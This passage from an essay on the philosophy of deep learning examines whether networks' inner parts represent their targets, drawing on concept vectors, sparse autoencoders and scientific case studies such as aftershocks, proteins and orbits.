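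The evidence is better for whole layers. Been Kim and colleagues developed testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. A user collects pictures that show a concept, such as the colour red, and others that don't. A simple classifier finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates the two groups, and the user then tests how moving along this direction affects the output. Kim and colleagues found that one network relied on red when it identified fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. A concept found this way can involve many units, as the number of apples does in the second basket network.

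A set of examples does not fix a single concept, a weakness of TCAV that Freiesleben and Räz both discuss. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the pictures, the direction TCAV finds might stand for "orange" instead of "basketball". Räz makes the same point about network dissection. Where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Network dissection also chooses from a fixed list of concepts, so it cannot find one that is missing from the list. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses and testing them on artificial data in which researchers have labelled the intermediate concepts.

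Despite these problems, Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts. In one of his examples, a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars apparently also learned the concept of an airplane. Räz writes that concepts also have distributed representations, sometimes across several layers, although Freiesleben lists him among those who place concepts in individual units. He suggests that the concepts in a layer may depend on one another, much as the boundaries between colours shift when a language uses more colour words. If so, a concept recoverable from one network could have no stable counterpart in another trained on different classes. This would partly support Duede's view that representation in networks is "largely global".

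Duede's scepticism is therefore well founded for single units but less secure for directions across a layer. TCAV gives some reason to think that directions in particular networks represent particular things, though not a strong reason, given Räz's doubts about the method.

### Would predictive success be a miracle?

Another argument for inner representation doesn't require looking inside a network. Philosophers of science have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?* (*Synthese*, May 2024), Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extend this argument to networks such as AlphaFold 2. They claim only that if the original argument is sound, the version for AI is too.

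Their version depends on how often success occurs. In their example for scientific theories, 90% of approximately true theories and 10% of the others succeed, and 30% of all theories succeed. Then 250 of every 1,000 theories must be approximately true. Of these, 225 succeed, along with 75 of the other 750, so a successful theory has a 75% chance of being approximately true. For AI, they replace "approximately true" with "accurately represents its target".

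The argument's weak point is the assumption that few systems succeed without accurate representation. If 250 in 1,000 systems were still accurate, but 40% of the inaccurate ones succeeded instead of 10%, there would be 300 inaccurate successes, and the chance that a successful system is accurate would fall to 43%. Carter's masked pictures suggest that a network can succeed on a benchmark without accurate representation, at least when the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures. Räz also notes that a model can predict well without representing its target adequately. The argument is more convincing for a network that succeeds on many new cases of a different kind, where memorized answers and shortcuts are less likely to help.

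Even if the argument works, it hardly conflicts with Duede's view of single units. Rowbottom and colleagues accept that any representations in AlphaFold 2's neural networks must be distributed, with no unit standing for a particular symbol. But they also claim that one large module, the Evoformer, identifies which parts of a protein are effectively in contact. A scientist could use its outputs to narrow down the protein's possible shapes. The Evoformer is a plausible example of a part that represents something, but its designers built it for a specific task, so it gives little support to the idea that ordinary training generally produces such parts.

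A successor paper, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), defends the weaker conclusion that predictive success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network. The authors consider this argument more plausible than the earlier one because it assumes less. The argument also concedes much of what Duede asks for, since a state can be a quasi-representation without standing for any part of the atmosphere.

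## What scientists can learn by looking inside a network

In the 2023 version of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede distinguishes between model-directed interpretation, which means studying the inside of a trained network to learn how it reaches its outputs, and world-directed interpretation, which means studying it to learn about its target. A hospital is doing model-directed interpretation when it checks whether its melanoma network relies on rulers in the photographs. A dermatologist who studies the same network to find out which marks on a mole are signs of cancer is doing world-directed interpretation.

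Scientists need more evidence to explain a phenomenon than to show how a network predicts it. Suppose chemists find a direction in a middle layer that separates compounds with balanced electric charges from the rest, and the network predicts stability less well when they remove it. They have learned that the network uses this direction. They may easily go on to say that the network "represents" charge balance, and then that they have learned why some compounds are stable. That last claim is about chemistry, and to support it they must also show that the direction stands for charge balance itself, rather than something that accompanies it in the data, and that charge balance affects the stability of real compounds.

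Model-directed interpretation needs only functional representation, but world-directed interpretation needs parts of the network to stand for parts of the target. Duede sees no good general reason to believe that they do. He concludes that scientists are not justified in inferring explanations of the world from a network's parameters. The abstract of the 2025 version of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* still claims immediate implications for explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems' outputs understandable.

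Even if the parts of a network had clear meanings, they would not be enough to explain the phenomenon it predicts. A network that forecasts storms might have a unit that stands for a barometer reading. That unit helps explain the forecast, but not why the storm happens, because the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

### Using a network without reading its insides

Duede's conclusion is compatible with many scientific uses of networks. Scientists can use a network to get hunches or to speed up a slow calculation. For example, a network that imitates a slow quantum-mechanical calculation lets chemists screen many compounds in the time the calculation takes for one. Scientists can also treat a network's predictions as data and test theories against them, but this requires more care, because a theory that agrees with the predictions may only share the network's mistakes.

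In separate work on opacity and discovery, Duede develops the idea about hunches using an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they defend them. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring on other evidence, so nobody has to defend the dream. Duede argues that an opaque network can guide discovery in a similar way, as long as scientists justify the resulting hypothesis independently of the network. Unlike a dream, a network also has a record of accuracy, which gives scientists some reason to pursue the ideas it leads them to.

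One of his cases is a 2018 study by Phoebe DeVries and colleagues, who trained a network to predict where aftershocks will occur after a large earthquake. They divided the ground into small cells, and the network classified each cell as having aftershocks or not. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random cell with an aftershock is rated higher than a random cell without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85.

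The team then compared the network's predictions with quantities that geophysicists already knew how to calculate. Three of these, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions, although geophysicists had not considered them relevant to aftershocks. The comparison did not require finding these quantities in the hidden layers. In Duede's view, a revised theory is justified by its fit with physical principles and with recorded aftershocks.

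Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported in 2019 that a logistic regression with two parameters did as well as the network. This suggests that deep learning was unnecessary here, but it does not weaken Duede's argument, because the value of the hint did not depend on what the hidden layers contained.

In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi uses the same distinction to argue that scientists should use black-box systems for discovery but not for justification. This guideline is hard to follow when people must act on an output before anyone can check it, as with a storm warning. The main justification available then is the network's track record, which Duede thinks typically falls short of the standards of scientific disciplines.

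### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

How much scientists can learn by looking inside a network depends partly on which parts they examine. Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used small artificial networks to study a possible reason, which they called superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across the units.

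Two units can hold three features in this way. Let the directions be

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−½, √3/2), u₃ = (−½, −√3/2),

which point away from one another like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). To read a feature, multiply the activations by its direction entry by entry, add the results, and replace any negative number with 0. Feature 1 then reads 1, while the others come to −½ and so read 0. The reading is perfect, even though the first unit responds to all three features. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each reads only ½. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

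A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions from the activations h of the network under study:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The list z usually has many more entries than h, but only a few can be nonzero at a time. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as this limit allows. Each entry of z measures how strongly one candidate feature is present, and the matching column of W₂ gives the feature's direction. "TopK" autoencoders enforce the limit by keeping only the k largest entries of z. An older type penalizes large entries in the loss.

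*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that features found with sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than directions from other methods. It also traces a language model's behaviour on one grammatical task to particular features. These features affected the model's output, which is evidence of functional representation.

### Whether the same features come back

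If a feature is a stable part of a network, whether a sparse autoencoder finds it should not depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Researchers can test this by training several autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed for those weights, and comparing the results.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They paired features from one autoencoder with features from the other and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most 46 degrees. That is a close match in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Only 42% of the features were shared. For the much larger model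 Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, the figure was 30%.

The problem persisted when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

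A larger experiment gave a more favourable result. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The 75% figure corresponds to Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, which also measure how often a feature has a match in another autoencoder. The studies used different language models, layers, numbers of features and matching rules, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

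The type of autoencoder also affects how stable the features are. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of features were unstable when they used the older penalty method with about the same number of active features. But these autoencoders gave a less complete description of the network, capturing about 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided the region differently. Similarly, the network that prices a basket of fruit can store either the numbers of apples and pears or their sum and difference. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that contained 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but those in the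 plane only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, the plane is a stable part of the network, although no direction within it is.

Deleting stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions of the next piece of text far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones did. This result directly supports functional representation.

The evidence for relational representation is weaker. Researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature, then check whether the description predicts which passages activate the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but some descriptions still predicted activations well. A description that predicts well is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a meaningful feature.

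All 96 autoencoders described the same trained GPT-2, so the experiment does not test whether another GPT-2, trained from different starting weights, would contain the same features. This gap is important for Duede's argument because two networks can make identical predictions with different internal workings, as the two lamp networks do. A feature that every autoencoder finds in one network may be peculiar to that network.

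### Whether features match known science

Researchers can test relational representation more directly when they already know which properties of the target matter. The Ising model, used earlier as a comparison for networks, is also a convenient target for them. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained ordinary, non-sparse autoencoders to reproduce 16-by-16 Ising grids. All the information had to pass through a narrow middle layer of 1, 8 or 64 numbers. They ran 972 trainings with different network sizes, training settings and random seeds, using 300,000 grids from near the critical temperature. The loss compared the grids point by point and did not include magnetization or energy.

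Most of the shallower networks learned magnetization first. Their early outputs were uniform grids at about the average value of the input grid. Boundaries between regions of up and down atoms, which a network needs to get the energy right, appeared only later. In a typical run with eight numbers in the middle, the energies of the outputs still ranged only from −512, where every neighbouring pair is aligned, to about −350, while those of the real grids went up to 0. The deepest networks often learned neither magnetization nor energy unless training used very small steps.

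When the middle layer had a single number, the networks used it mainly to reproduce averages. That number is a good candidate for a part that represents an aspect of the target. It is a functional representation because the whole output depends on it, and a relational one to the extent that it corresponds to magnetization, which anyone can calculate independently from the grid. But the design forced all the information through one number, and an average is about the easiest summary to learn. The energy result mostly concerns the output grids, so it supports the claim that the whole network represents the target relationally more than the claim that any inner part does.

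Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders to extract features from ESM-2, a network that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They compared these features with labels in Swiss-Prot, a database where curators record details such as binding sites. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with known biological concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 of the network's individual neurons per layer clearly matched a concept, and these covered 15 concepts.

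ESM-2 learned from sequences without these labels, so the labels are an independent check on relational representation. The correlations alone do not establish functional representation, because they do not show that ESM-2 uses the features to fill in amino acids. To show that, researchers have to change a feature and see whether the predictions change. Still, the contrast between features and units supports Duede's doubts about single units but weakens his more general doubt about inner parts.

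The features can also help biologists study proteins. If a feature that normally marks a binding site is active on an unlabelled stretch of a protein, the database may be missing a label, and biologists can look for the site in the laboratory. They would then be using the network's internals, not just its outputs, to learn about the world. But the justification for their conclusion would come from the laboratory, as Duede's account of discovery requires.

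Planetary orbits gave a worse result. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in their 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It learned to predict the planets' paths accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. A program that searched for a formula to fit the network's force predictions did not find Newton's. It found physically meaningless formulas that changed with the sample of solar systems.

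The network failed the independent check, which was Newton's law. Its inner states were functional representations, since they produced good predictions of orbits, but the experiment produced no evidence that any of them represented force. Vafa and colleagues infer that the network relied on task-specific rules of thumb, which resemble the patchwork Freeborn describes.

The failure does not rule out every kind of inner representation. The activations might contain information about force even if the network did not use it when it learned the new task. The network might also have represented some other real property of the orbits. Johannes Kepler accurately described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, so predicting orbits well does not require representing force.

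### Properties for which scientists have no concept

Scientists already knew about magnetization, Swiss-Prot labels and Newton's law. Boge argues that networks may also track properties for which scientists have no concept. He calls an inner state that functions as a concept a "functional concept proxy", a term that leaves open whether the state matches any human concept.

The title of Boge's paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Critics of networks often worry about similar shortcuts. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" is a network that succeeds by detecting something important that people do not recognize. Researchers who compared the network's features with known concepts might dismiss the most interesting feature as noise or give it the nearest familiar name.

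In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of its target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of ideal scientific understanding, partly because they are "symbolically misaligned". Roughly, a network can capture a regularity without having inner symbols that correspond to what it describes.

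Boge's possibility would support Duede's advice for a different reason. Even if parts of a network represented parts of the target, scientists could not use them to explain the target, because they would not know what each part of the network represented. They would have to define the new property without mentioning the network, then measure it in the target. DeVries and colleagues had an easier task with their aftershock network because the quantities that matched its predictions already had names and formulas.
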